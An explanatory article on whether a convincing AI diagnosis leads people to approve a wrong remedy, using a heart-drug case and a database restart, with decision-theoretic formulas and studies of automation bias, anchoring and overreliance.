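# Does a convincing AI diagnosis make people approve the wrong remediation?

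## Diagnosis and remediation as two separate judgments

AI systems help people diagnose problems in patients, machines and computer programs, and many also propose remedies. Often a person then reads the proposal and the reasons for it, and approves or rejects it. Researchers in medicine, aviation, process control and software engineering have studied how well people make this decision. One open question is whether a convincing diagnosis makes people too ready to approve the proposed remedy, including when the diagnosis is right and only the remedy is wrong.

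Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a fast, uneven pulse. An AI system reads the electrocardiogram (the trace of the heart's electrical activity) and correctly identifies atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting. It points to the features of the trace that show the disorder, then proposes intravenous diltiazem, a drug that slows the heart. But diltiazem is unsafe for this patient, whose left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, is badly weakened. An ultrasound scan from last year shows the weakness, but it is filed elsewhere in the record.

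The *diagnosis* is the statement of what is wrong and what is causing it, in this case that atrial fibrillation is producing the fast pulse. The *remediation* is the action proposed to fix the problem. In other fields, it might be a repair, a cockpit procedure or a software change. The *explanation* is the set of reasons the system gives, whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer. *Approval* is the doctor's decision to let the infusion start. *Carry-over* is any increase in the doctor's confidence in the drug that comes from believing the diagnosis.

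Current guidance supports treating diltiazem as unsafe here. Doctors give it to slow the passage of signals from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart, but it also weakens the heart's contraction. The 2023 atrial fibrillation guideline from the American Heart Association and its partner societies therefore bases its advice on the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. For a stable patient with a fast rate, diltiazem is a first-line choice if the ejection fraction is above 40%. For a patient with moderate or severe weakness of the left ventricle, the guideline classes intravenous diltiazem as "Harm", which means doctors should not give it. *Treatment of supraventricular arrhythmias in critical care patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, reports that European guidance from 2024 also uses a 40% cutoff, but the review's own advice allows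 the drug down to 35%.

The evidence behind the warning is fairly thin and comes mainly from two retrospective analyses of hospital records. In one, heart failure symptoms worsened in 33% of patients with weak hearts who received diltiazem, compared with 15% of those who received metoprolol, a beta blocker. The other linked diltiazem to more kidney injury in patients with a reduced ejection fraction. Neither found more deaths in hospital with diltiazem. Still, the rule is clear, and doctors can use digoxin instead, or amiodarone for the critically ill.

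The proposal is plausible because diltiazem works so well in other patients. In a trial the guideline cites, of 150 people without major additional illnesses, it controlled heart rate in 90%, against 74% for both digoxin and amiodarone. A doctor who has seen it work many times has good reason to expect diltiazem after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

### The four combinations

A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and so can the action, which gives four cases. All four can arise with the same drug.

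| | Diltiazem suits the patient | Diltiazem is unsafe for the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Diagnosis right** | Atrial fibrillation in a patient whose heart pumps normally | Atrial fibrillation in a patient with a weakened left ventricle |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | Atrial flutter, a related disorder, mistaken for atrial fibrillation; the drug slows both | A fast pulse caused by blood loss, mistaken for atrial fibrillation; the heart is racing to keep the blood pressure up |

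Wrong diagnoses sometimes lead to acceptable treatment, as in the flutter case. One of the trials behind the guideline enrolled patients with either rhythm. Of the 23 who received a diltiazem infusion, 17 kept a therapeutic response for 24 hours, compared with none of the 21 on placebo.

A right diagnosis with a wrong action is probably the hardest error of the four to notice, because checking the diagnosis doesn't reveal the wrong action. When the AI mistakes blood loss for atrial fibrillation, a careful look at the electrocardiogram can expose the mistake and remove the reason for giving the drug. When the diagnosis is right but the drug is wrong, the same look confirms the diagnosis. The evidence against the drug is in the ultrasound report, and nothing on the electrocardiogram gives the doctor a reason to open it. This argument doesn't show how often people check such evidence anyway.

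AI systems seem to be weaker at choosing actions than at diagnosing conditions. In *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the attending physician in cases reconstructed from 3,509 hospital admissions. The models had to request information before committing to diagnoses, drugs and procedures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the hospital record, they scored 0.51 for discharge diagnoses and 0.17 for management actions.

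Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The benchmark treats the hospital's treatment as the correct answer, even though more than one treatment is often correct. A model that chose diltiazem where the record shows a beta blocker would earn at most a tenth of the credit, although the guideline accepts either for a patient with a strong heart. The two scores are also separate averages, so they don't show how often a model got the diagnosis right and the treatment wrong, but they make it hard to believe that such cases are rare.

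Experiments on how people respond to automated advice have mostly paired a wrong diagnosis with the wrong action that follows from it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a typical setup. Participants, 56 engineering students in the first experiment, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an automated aid named the fault, and the participant had to send the matching repair order. If the aid reported a leaking valve when a sensor had failed, the valve repair was wrong too. Participants could usually verify the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, and doing so properly also protected them against the wrong repair. Rereading the electrocardiogram does not protect the doctor in the heartbeat case against the wrong treatment, so results from experiments like this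 one apply only partly to that case.

### What an action needs beyond a correct diagnosis

Medical educators have made a similar distinction. *Management reasoning scripts*, a 2022 study of simulated consultations, treats management reasoning as a different activity from diagnostic reasoning and says it must combine the clinical findings with the patient's preferences, the circumstances and the available resources. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (2024) adds that treatment needs continued monitoring and adjustment, whereas a diagnosis often starts from one working answer at one time. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (2009) gives the clearest example, a patient with poorly controlled diabetes for whom all the biomedical evidence supports several insulin injections a day. But she lives alone, has little family support, and has arthritis so severe that she cannot inject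 herself, so the standard treatment will not work even though the diagnosis is not in doubt.

At least six conditions have to hold before an action is appropriate, and a correct diagnosis settles none of them completely.

- Nothing about the patient or system rules the action out. The weakened ventricle is a contraindication of this kind, and so, in a practical sense, are the arthritic hands.
- It acts on the right target. A severe infection can set off atrial fibrillation, and slowing the heart then leaves the infection untreated. In software, a correct repair applied to the wrong server fixes nothing.
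- Its scope matches the problem. A plan that slows the heart but leaves out the anticoagulant that many of these patients need to prevent a stroke is too narrow. Restarting a whole data centre to clear one stuck process is too broad.
- Its side effects are acceptable. In a trial of 60 critically ill patients cited in the guideline, diltiazem controlled the heart rate better than amiodarone over 24 hours, but it more often lowered blood pressure so far that doctors had to stop it.
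- Someone can undo it, or it wears off, if it proves to be a mistake. The guideline lists a half-life of 9 minutes for esmolol, 3 to 5 hours for intravenous diltiazem, and 9 to 36 days for intravenous amiodarone. The same misjudgment costs very different amounts with each drug.
- The timing is right. Diltiazem lowered the heart rate within 5 minutes in one small trial, where digoxin took 3 hours. And the advice on all these drugs assumes a stable patient; someone whose circulation is failing may need an electric shock to restore the rhythm at once.

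The scope of an AI's plan deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the plan's most serious fault is often something missing from it. A person who approves an incomplete plan may find no fault in any line of it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in 100 real cases that general physicians had referred for advice. Depending on the AI system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was safer than inaction.

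### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates finding a problem from choosing a response. It divides the work a machine can take over into four stages. In the first, acquiring information, a monitor records a patient's heartbeat. In the second, analysing it, software labels the rhythm as atrial fibrillation. In the third, selecting an action, the software proposes diltiazem. In the fourth, carrying the action out, a pump delivers the drug. Designers can choose how much to automate each stage independently. Diagnosis belongs to the second stage and remediation to the third, and a person's approval comes between the third and the fourth.

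Manzey and colleagues gave different participants different versions of the aid, based on these stages. One version identified the fault and left the response to the operator. Another also listed the actions to take. The most automated version also carried out the actions after the operator confirmed both the diagnosis and the plan in a single step. An operator who was sure about the fault but unsure about the plan couldn't indicate that, and many real approval buttons have the same limitation.

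Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control-room work, agree with an earlier critique that schemes based on the steps of human information processing, such as the four-stage model, may poorly describe how operators behave in complex systems. Doctors, for example, often have a treatment in mind before they settle on a diagnosis. The four stages are still useful for recording which part of the work the machine has done, but there is good reason not to use them to predict behaviour.

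### Terms for the errors

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. For example, a doctor might read the AI's summary and never open the ultrasound report. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. That review predates language models by more than a decade, and the aids it covers did not produce fluent written arguments for their answers.

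A person makes a *commission error* when they follow an aid's wrong advice, as when the doctor starts the diltiazem. Some medical researchers, including Wu and colleagues, use "commission" for a harmful recommendation by the AI itself. From here on, the term refers to the person's error.

*Overreliance* is the broader habit of accepting AI output that is wrong, whether the output is a diagnosis or an action. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) gives an example from African primary care. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the system's responses, or 7.8%. They judged that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those cases, partly adopted it in 42, and not acted on it in 48. Clinicians therefore followed at least part of the advice in 67 of the 115 cases. The count covers harmful recommendations of every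 kind, regardless of how good the diagnosis behind them was.

*Underreliance* is the opposite, rejecting AI output that is right. A doctor underrelies by refusing diltiazem for a patient with a strong heart only because a machine suggested it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the older terms "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for underreliance, and mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

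Rejecting good advice is common in medicine too. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial from 2026, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs tied to alerts that the clinician's documented plan might be wrong or harmful. They rated about 92% of the outputs safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6%. Any explanation of why people approve bad actions must be consistent with the fact that they also reject many good ones. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to reject even more good actions.

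### The claim as three premises

The worry about convincing diagnoses can now be put as three premises:

1. Convincing explanations raise people's belief in a diagnosis even when it is wrong.
2. That belief carries over to the proposed action more than it should.
3. The checks people make before approving do not catch the error.

The second premise includes the words "more than it should" because some carry-over is reasonable. A correct diagnosis makes the standard treatment more likely to be right, and the reasonable amount of carry-over depends on how much more likely. The premise is about carry-over beyond that amount. One possible cause is *anchoring*, in which an earlier value or claim influences a later judgment more than its worth as evidence justifies.

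The heartbeat case does not need the first premise. The diagnosis is right and the doctor is right to believe it, so the case depends only on the other two premises. Even strong evidence that people believe persuasive wrong diagnoses would therefore not settle this case.

People may also approve a wrong action because they lack the knowledge to reject it. A doctor who does not know the rule about ejection fraction will approve the diltiazem however the diagnosis is presented. Counting wrong approvals does not show whether the cause was this gap in knowledge or carry-over from the diagnosis. A better experiment would show the same wrong action to two groups, give only one of them a persuasive and correct diagnosis, and compare how often each group approves.

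## How much a correct diagnosis should count in favour of an action

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much carry-over from a diagnosis to an action is reasonable.

Suppose an online service is failing. An AI system concludes that the service has run out of database connections, the limited number of links through which programs reach the database, and proposes restarting the main database. An engineer has to approve or refuse. A restart closes every connection, which often clears this fault, but it also cuts off every other program using the database. The probability that the restart is right is:

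**P(action right) = P(D) · P(A|D) + P(not D) · P(A|not D)**

Here D means that the diagnosis is right, and A means that the restart is the right action. The diagnosis is right with probability P(D) and wrong with probability P(not D) = 1 − P(D). The restart is the right action with probability P(A|D) if the diagnosis is right and P(A|not D) if it is wrong.

Suppose the engineer puts P(D) at 0.7, P(A|D) at 0.8 and P(A|not D) at 0.1. P(A|D) is below 1 because one faulty program may be using up the connections, in which case it would be better to restart only that program. P(A|not D) is above 0 because restarts sometimes clear other faults. P(A) is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59.

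If the engineer becomes certain of the diagnosis, the figure rises only to 0.80. Evidence about the diagnosis can therefore add at most 21 points, and the remaining one-in-five risk comes entirely from the action. With these numbers, each 10-point increase in confidence in the diagnosis justifies a 7-point increase in confidence in the restart, because 0.8 minus 0.1 is 0.7.

An engineer can be overconfident in the restart in two ways. They may believe the diagnosis more than the evidence warrants, then correctly calculate the restart's chance of being right from that belief. Their mistake is then about the diagnosis. Or they may be rightly certain of the diagnosis and still put the restart's chance of being right at 0.95. Only the second error is excess carry-over, and it is the one that matters in the heartbeat case. P(A|D) also has to describe the case at hand. If the engineer learns that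 a restart now would corrupt a half-finished data transfer, P(A|D) may fall close to zero, and being more confident in the diagnosis would not justify the restart.

### Do people do the sum?

People often treat the most likely explanation as if it were certain. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) gives the example of a furry animal seen from a distance, which is 70% likely to be a rabbit and 30% likely to be a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do, the chance that the animal hops is about 57%. Someone who assumes it is a rabbit will answer 80%.

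In one of their experiments, participants read that a lake had a 65% chance of containing one species of snail and a 35% chance of containing another. For some lakes the less likely species "occasionally" came with a growth of bacteria, and for others it "usually" did. This should have raised estimates of the chance of bacteria, but the average went from 66 to 61 on a 100-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told another group that "occasionally" meant about 20% and "usually" about 80%, the average rose by 14 points, compared with the 21 that the formula justifies. So people can take the less likely possibility into account, but they seem not to do it unprompted. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports the same habit across eight studies.

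The evidence is less clear when people choose an action instead of making a prediction. In *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014) asked people, for example, which careers book to bring to a student who was 65% likely to study science and 35% likely to study business. Participants picked the book that was best across both possibilities 55.9% of the time in the first experiment and 70.4% in two later ones. But they also picked that kind of book in 24.3% and 33.5% of cases where one subject was so likely that they should have ignored the other. People often considered both possibilities, but they weren't very good at judging when they needed to.

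All these participants were shown the less likely possibility. When an AI system names only one cause, the engineer has to think of the others, which probably makes the shortcut of ignoring them more tempting. This shortcut inflates confidence only when the action suits the other possible causes less well. If every plausible fault called for a restart, ignoring the alternatives would do no harm.

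### The threshold for approval

Whether 0.59 is high enough depends on how much a right restart helps and how much a wrong one harms. Suppose a right restart is worth 3 and a wrong one −9, relative to refusing. If p is the probability that the restart is right, approving is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so 0.59 would be too low.

Medicine has long had a similar rule, Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If B is 3 and H is 9, the threshold is 0.75. The original rule applies this threshold to the probability of disease. In the database case, a correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong action, so the threshold has to apply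 to the probability that the action is right. To reach it, the engineer would need to be about 93% sure of the diagnosis.

If the probability that a restart is right is 0.59, approving it loses 1.92 on average. An engineer persuaded that the diagnosis is certain puts that probability at 0.80, expects a gain of 0.6, and approves. If a wrong restart lost 15 instead of 9, approval would require a probability of at least 0.83, so even a certain diagnosis would not justify it.

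Doctors make many treatment decisions after the diagnosis is settled. When a patient has had a blood clot, for example, they must decide whether another is likely enough to justify more treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a separate risk threshold for these decisions by dividing the harm of the treatment by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and a bleed were as bad as a clot, treatment would make sense once the risk of another clot passed 2.5%.

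The engineer can also check before deciding, and checking the action is worth about four times as much as checking the diagnosis. A perfect test of the diagnosis would confirm it 70% of the time, and approving would then be worth 0.6, so the test is worth 0.42 on average. A perfect test of the action would let the engineer approve every right restart and reject every wrong one, which is worth 0.59 × 3, or 1.77.

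### What a convincing explanation is worth

How much an explanation should raise belief in a diagnosis depends on how often equally convincing explanations accompany wrong diagnoses. Suppose convincing explanations accompanied 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. Hearing one would triple the odds that the diagnosis is right, from 7:3 to 7:1. P(D) would rise to 0.875 and the restart's probability to 0.71, still below the threshold. To justify approval, convincing explanations would have to be about 5.6 times as common with right diagnoses as with wrong ones.

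If explanations sound equally good either way, hearing a good one should change nothing. The figure stays at 0.59 and approval is a mistake.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, build a formal model on that assumption. In the model, the AI composes its reasons from what it has observed, regardless of the truth, so the reasons are equally good on average whether its answer is right or wrong. A reader who still treats their quality as evidence multiplies the weight on the AI's answer by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. In the database case, a λ of about 1.7 and a flawless-sounding explanation would be enough to move the engineer past the threshold.

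This argument applies only to how convincing an explanation sounds. The explanation's content can still help, for instance by quoting a log entry that the engineer missed and can look up. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that an explanation would not change the choice of an ideal decision-maker who had already taken in the whole case and the AI's recommendation. Engineers dealing with an outage have rarely taken in the whole case.

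### Measuring the effect

A study that reports only how often people approved wrong actions can't show whether explanations made them worse at telling right actions from wrong ones or more willing to approve any action. The study should also report how often they approved right actions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study human oversight of AI. The theory uses both approval rates to measure this ability separately from people's general willingness to approve.

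H (hits) is the share of right actions that people approve, and F (false alarms) is the share of wrong actions they approve. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well someone tells right actions from wrong ones. At zero, they approve both equally often.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much it takes to get their approval. A negative value means a general readiness to approve.

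The invented results below show how these can differ. The last column uses the stakes of the database case, with 59% of proposals right.

| | Right actions approved | Wrong actions approved | d′ | c | Average value per proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | +0.13 |
| Explanation makes people readier to approve | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
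| Explanation helps people tell actions apart | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 | +0.95 |
| Explanation makes actions harder to tell apart | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | −0.61 |

In the second row, people are as good at telling right actions from wrong ones as they were without an explanation, but a small gain has become a loss. Whether a shift in the criterion does harm depends on the stakes and on how many proposals are right. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They also warn that a test that rewards people only for catching errors rewards them for suspecting everything. In the database case, the best policy is to approve the restart only after seeing further evidence that is at least 2.1 times as likely if the restart is right as if it is wrong.

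Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these measures to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people's first judgment, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and generally reluctant to take either. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 variants, which did not consistently change either measure. None of the tasks involved remediation, but the results are a reason not to assume that explanations always push people towards approval.

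In one experiment, longer explanations made reviewers less likely to approve correct recommendations, though the reviewers were AI models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations. The recommendation and the evidence stayed fixed while the account of how the recommender had checked its work grew longer. Together the models caught more than 99% of the errors throughout, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A single accuracy score would have hidden that this model had become more likely to reject recommendations in general.

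A wrong approval may also be reasonable, because an engineer who approves actions that are 95% likely to be right will sometimes approve a wrong one. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the difference in performance into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases.

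### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The ideal experiment would give experienced engineers a series of recorded incidents, each with an AI diagnosis and a proposed action. It would vary four things independently: whether the diagnosis is right, whether the action is right, whether the diagnosis comes with an explanation, and whether the engineer sees the diagnosis or the action first. Each engineer would see only one of the 16 resulting versions of each incident. A control group would work through the same incidents without the AI, choosing an action from a list that includes the one the AI proposed.

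The explanation should argue only for the diagnosis, because reasons for the action would also change P(A|D), the probability that the action is right given that the diagnosis is correct. The fact that makes the action wrong should be in a record that engineers can open, so that the researchers can see who opens it. The researchers should also test beforehand that the engineers know the relevant rule. Otherwise, they could mistake ignorance of the rule for confidence carried over from the diagnosis to the action.

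| Premise | Comparison | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing explanations raise belief in wrong diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses, with and without an explanation | Engineers rate the wrong diagnosis as more probable when they see the explanation |
| Belief carries over to the action more than it should | Right diagnosis and wrong action, with and without an explanation, and in both orders | Confidence in the action rises further than the engineer's own figures justify, or approval is higher when the diagnosis comes first |
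| Checks before approval miss the error | Wrong actions, with the AI and without it | With the AI, fewer engineers open the decisive record, or more choose the action after reading it |

For the second premise, the researchers would ask each engineer for all the probabilities in the formula, then compare the engineer's stated confidence in the action with the figure the other answers imply. Johnson and colleagues used a version of this method in their snail experiments. Asking for the numbers may prompt people to do the calculation, so half the engineers should only approve or refuse the action. The comparison of orders doesn't need the numbers, because the two order groups end up with the same information and a difference between them can't be justified carry-over.

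The control group shows how many engineers would have chosen the wrong action anyway. If 20% choose it without the AI and 60% approve it with the AI, and nobody who already favoured it changes their mind, the AI has persuaded half of the remaining 80%.

Khanna and colleagues carried out part of this design. They randomly assigned 257 medical students to see AI advice with or without an explanation, and recorded the students' probabilities before and after the advice. But the students chose among five drugs and had no separate diagnosis to judge, so the experiment could not measure whether their judgment of a diagnosis affected their judgment of a drug.

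Researchers would also have to make sure that people read the explanations, because an unread explanation will appear to have no effect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside an explanation, and 87% of the participants who were shown it failed to follow it. The test was hard to pass, though, and it came in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer.

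The proportion of wrong proposals also needs care, because it affects how readily engineers should approve an action. If half the actions are wrong, engineers will soon notice and grow wary. At the same stakes, they should then approve only if the evidence favours the action by at least 3 to 1. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they should approve unless the evidence counts against the action by more than about 6 to 1. Approval rates from the first setting would therefore be a poor guide to those in the second, though the engineers' ability to tell right actions from wrong ones might differ less between the two.

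## Why an explanation given first might sway the later judgment

A doctor who believes a diagnosis may be too ready to approve the drug proposed with it. At least four psychological mechanisms could cause this, and each would call for a different fix.

*Anchoring* is the best-known explanation. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 how people who start from a given number adjust away from it too little, even when the number is irrelevant. One account is that adjusting takes effort, so people stop as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible. In the heartbeat case, a doctor who sees "diltiazem" on the screen would start from that drug and think about alternatives only until diltiazem looked acceptable. Anchoring in the strict sense explains the influence of the AI's recommendation better than that of its diagnosis, because a diagnosis isn't a value on the same scale as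 a judgment about a drug.

People also believe a claim more strongly after explaining it or imagining that it is true. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in 1991 and proposed that people who explain a claim temporarily treat it as true and read the evidence in that light. A doctor who follows the AI's argument from the heart trace to atrial fibrillation does something similar, although reading an argument takes less work than making one up. This would strengthen the doctor's belief in the diagnosis, but it would strengthen belief in diltiazem only if the doctor also pictured the drug working.

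*Premature closure* is a medical term for ending the search for other possibilities once a plausible diagnosis is found. Doctors mostly use it to explain missed diagnoses. In the heartbeat case the diagnosis is right, but the doctor would make a similar mistake when choosing the treatment, considering the case solved before looking for reasons against the drug. The doctor could do this without overrating diltiazem, simply by never asking whether it is safe.

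Finally, the doctor may reason that a system good enough to find the cause is good enough to choose the remedy. A correct diagnosis supports this inference, but only weakly. Suppose the doctor thinks the system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets 95% of diagnoses and 90% of actions right, and a weak one gets 70% and 50%. One correct diagnosis raises the chance that the system is strong from 50% to 58%, and the expected share of right actions from 70% to 73%. A doctor who then expects 90% of actions to be right is far too confident. Lu and colleagues also found a gap between language models' diagnoses and their choice of actions, which is another reason to be careful with this inference.

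All four mechanisms can end in the same wrong approval, but they predict different things about when it will happen.

| Mechanism | What should strengthen it | What should weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Seeing the proposed action before forming a view; haste | More time to think; better knowledge of the case |
| Explaining | Following or composing an argument for the diagnosis | Working out how the diagnosis or the action could be wrong |
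| Premature closure | A diagnosis that seems to settle the case | Putting the fact that rules out the action on the same screen |
| Inferring competence | One system giving both the diagnosis and the action | Different systems giving each; a known record of poor actions |

### Matching the action to the cause

Many treatments work by acting on a cause, so people also have an ordinary reason to let a diagnosis guide the action. Experiments in mental health suggest that even professionals rely heavily on this reasoning.

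Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, gave American mental health clinicians short descriptions of patients with conditions such as depression and social phobia. Each description came with either a biological explanation about genes and the brain or a psychosocial one about the patient's life history. The researchers swapped the explanations between patients so that the symptoms could not account for the results. Clinicians who read the biological explanation rated psychotherapy as less effective and, except for schizophrenia, medication as more effective. In a third study, with 106 clinicians, the ratings moved in the same directions even though every patient had both kinds of cause and only the emphasis varied.

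Students and patients respond in much the same way. *A Broad Examination of Mental Health Literacy Among College Students* describes a 2003 experiment by Iselin and Addis, in which 36 undergraduates and 36 mental health clients read about people with depression. Participants rated psychotherapy as more helpful when the stated cause was psychological, and medication as more helpful when it was physical.

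Some of this shift may be reasonable, since a different cause can call for a different treatment. But psychotherapy can help with depression whatever its cause, and specialists often consider a combination of therapy and medication the best option. Clinicians who rated psychotherapy lower because of a paragraph about genes probably inferred too much from the cause. However, the clinicians in these experiments gave ratings rather than making decisions, and nobody proposed a treatment for them to approve.

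Explanations can also make action seem less necessary. In a 2009 study by Kim and LoSavio, people who read a causal explanation of someone's psychological symptoms saw less need for treatment than people who read no explanation did.

The largest experiments on this question gave people accurate causal information and then asked them to choose an action. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people to advise a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8% picked a healthy diet, which the researchers counted as the right answer. Among those who saw a diagram of what affects body weight, 80.1% picked it. Text with the same content had a similar effect.

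Two wrong answers became more common with the diagram. The share recommending a 30-minute walk every weekend rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share recommending that the student avoid friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. Exercise does affect weight, but one short walk a week does very little. Some of these people were shown a correct cause and chose a poor action aimed at it.

In a second experiment, about managing type 2 diabetes, a diagram raised correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without the disease. Correct answers fell from 61.5% to 50.0% among people with it, but there were only 23 of them, too few to support a conclusion. When Zheng and colleagues repeated both experiments with new participants, the diagram again made answers about weight less accurate and answers about diabetes more accurate. They suspect that people struggle to combine a diagram with beliefs they already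 hold. By contrast, in an invented setting about switches on a conveyor belt, 92% of participants who saw a diagram answered correctly.

The repeat also measured how confident people were in their answers. On the familiar topic of weight, the diagram cut the share who were very confident from 82.6% to 69.5%. On diabetes, it raised that share from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without experience of the disease. This counts against the idea that a good account of the cause always makes people surer of what to do. If the pattern holds for AI diagnoses, newcomers to a field are at greater risk of excess carry-over than people with settled views. The newcomers' confidence was mostly justified here, because the diagram pointed to the best answer. The experiments didn't test a diagram that was accurate but made a bad action look good, as happens in the heartbeat case.

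### How far an AI's answer pulls

Researchers have studied anchoring on AI more directly. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, built it into the formula for updating beliefs. For a choice between two answers, their model is:

**final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ**

Each of the first two terms measures how much more likely that evidence is under one answer than under the other. An ideal reasoner sets all three exponents to 1. Someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1, so they count its output more than once. In the database case, a convincing explanation ought to triple the odds that the diagnosis is right, but with a β of 2 it would multiply them by nine. The engineer would then be 95% sure of the diagnosis and would estimate the restart's chance of being right at 0.77, just above the threshold of 0.75. The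 correct figure is 0.71.

In the experiment that accompanied the model, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw facts such as each student's absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. In 8 of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

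Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time helps people adjust away from the anchor. That may be right, but the experiment had no group working without the AI. People may judge students better in 25 seconds than in 10, and they would then catch more wrong predictions even if nothing anchored them. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of its predictions in the test were right. Anyone who believed the 85% figure had good reason to agree with the AI.

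In a more recent study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Participants first worked alone, then estimated the same images two weeks later with help from a working AI system. They saw the AI's estimate, along with the cells it had detected and example images as an explanation. For half the images in each round they had only 10 seconds. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

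A standard measure of how far advice moves someone is the *weight of advice*:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a regression on all 560 assisted estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the person's own first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown running and 0.41 without it. A related measure of reliance also rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

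The researchers also counted the cases where an estimate crossed 25%, the minimum for one common type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 cases, a participant moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led a participant to move from the wrong side to the correct one. Even so, participants were more accurate on average with the AI. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

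Evidence from other settings on the effects of time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on automation when time was short, and another in which time pressure did not affect anchoring in consumers' price judgments.

### Anchoring or sensible updating?

Moving towards good advice is rational, so a weight above zero doesn't show bias. If two estimates are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by its reliability:

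**best weight on the AI = σ²(person) / (σ²(person) + σ²(AI))**

Here σ is the typical size of the person's or the AI's errors. The AI's weight should be 0.5 if both are equally accurate, and 0.2 if the AI's errors are typically twice as large as the person's.

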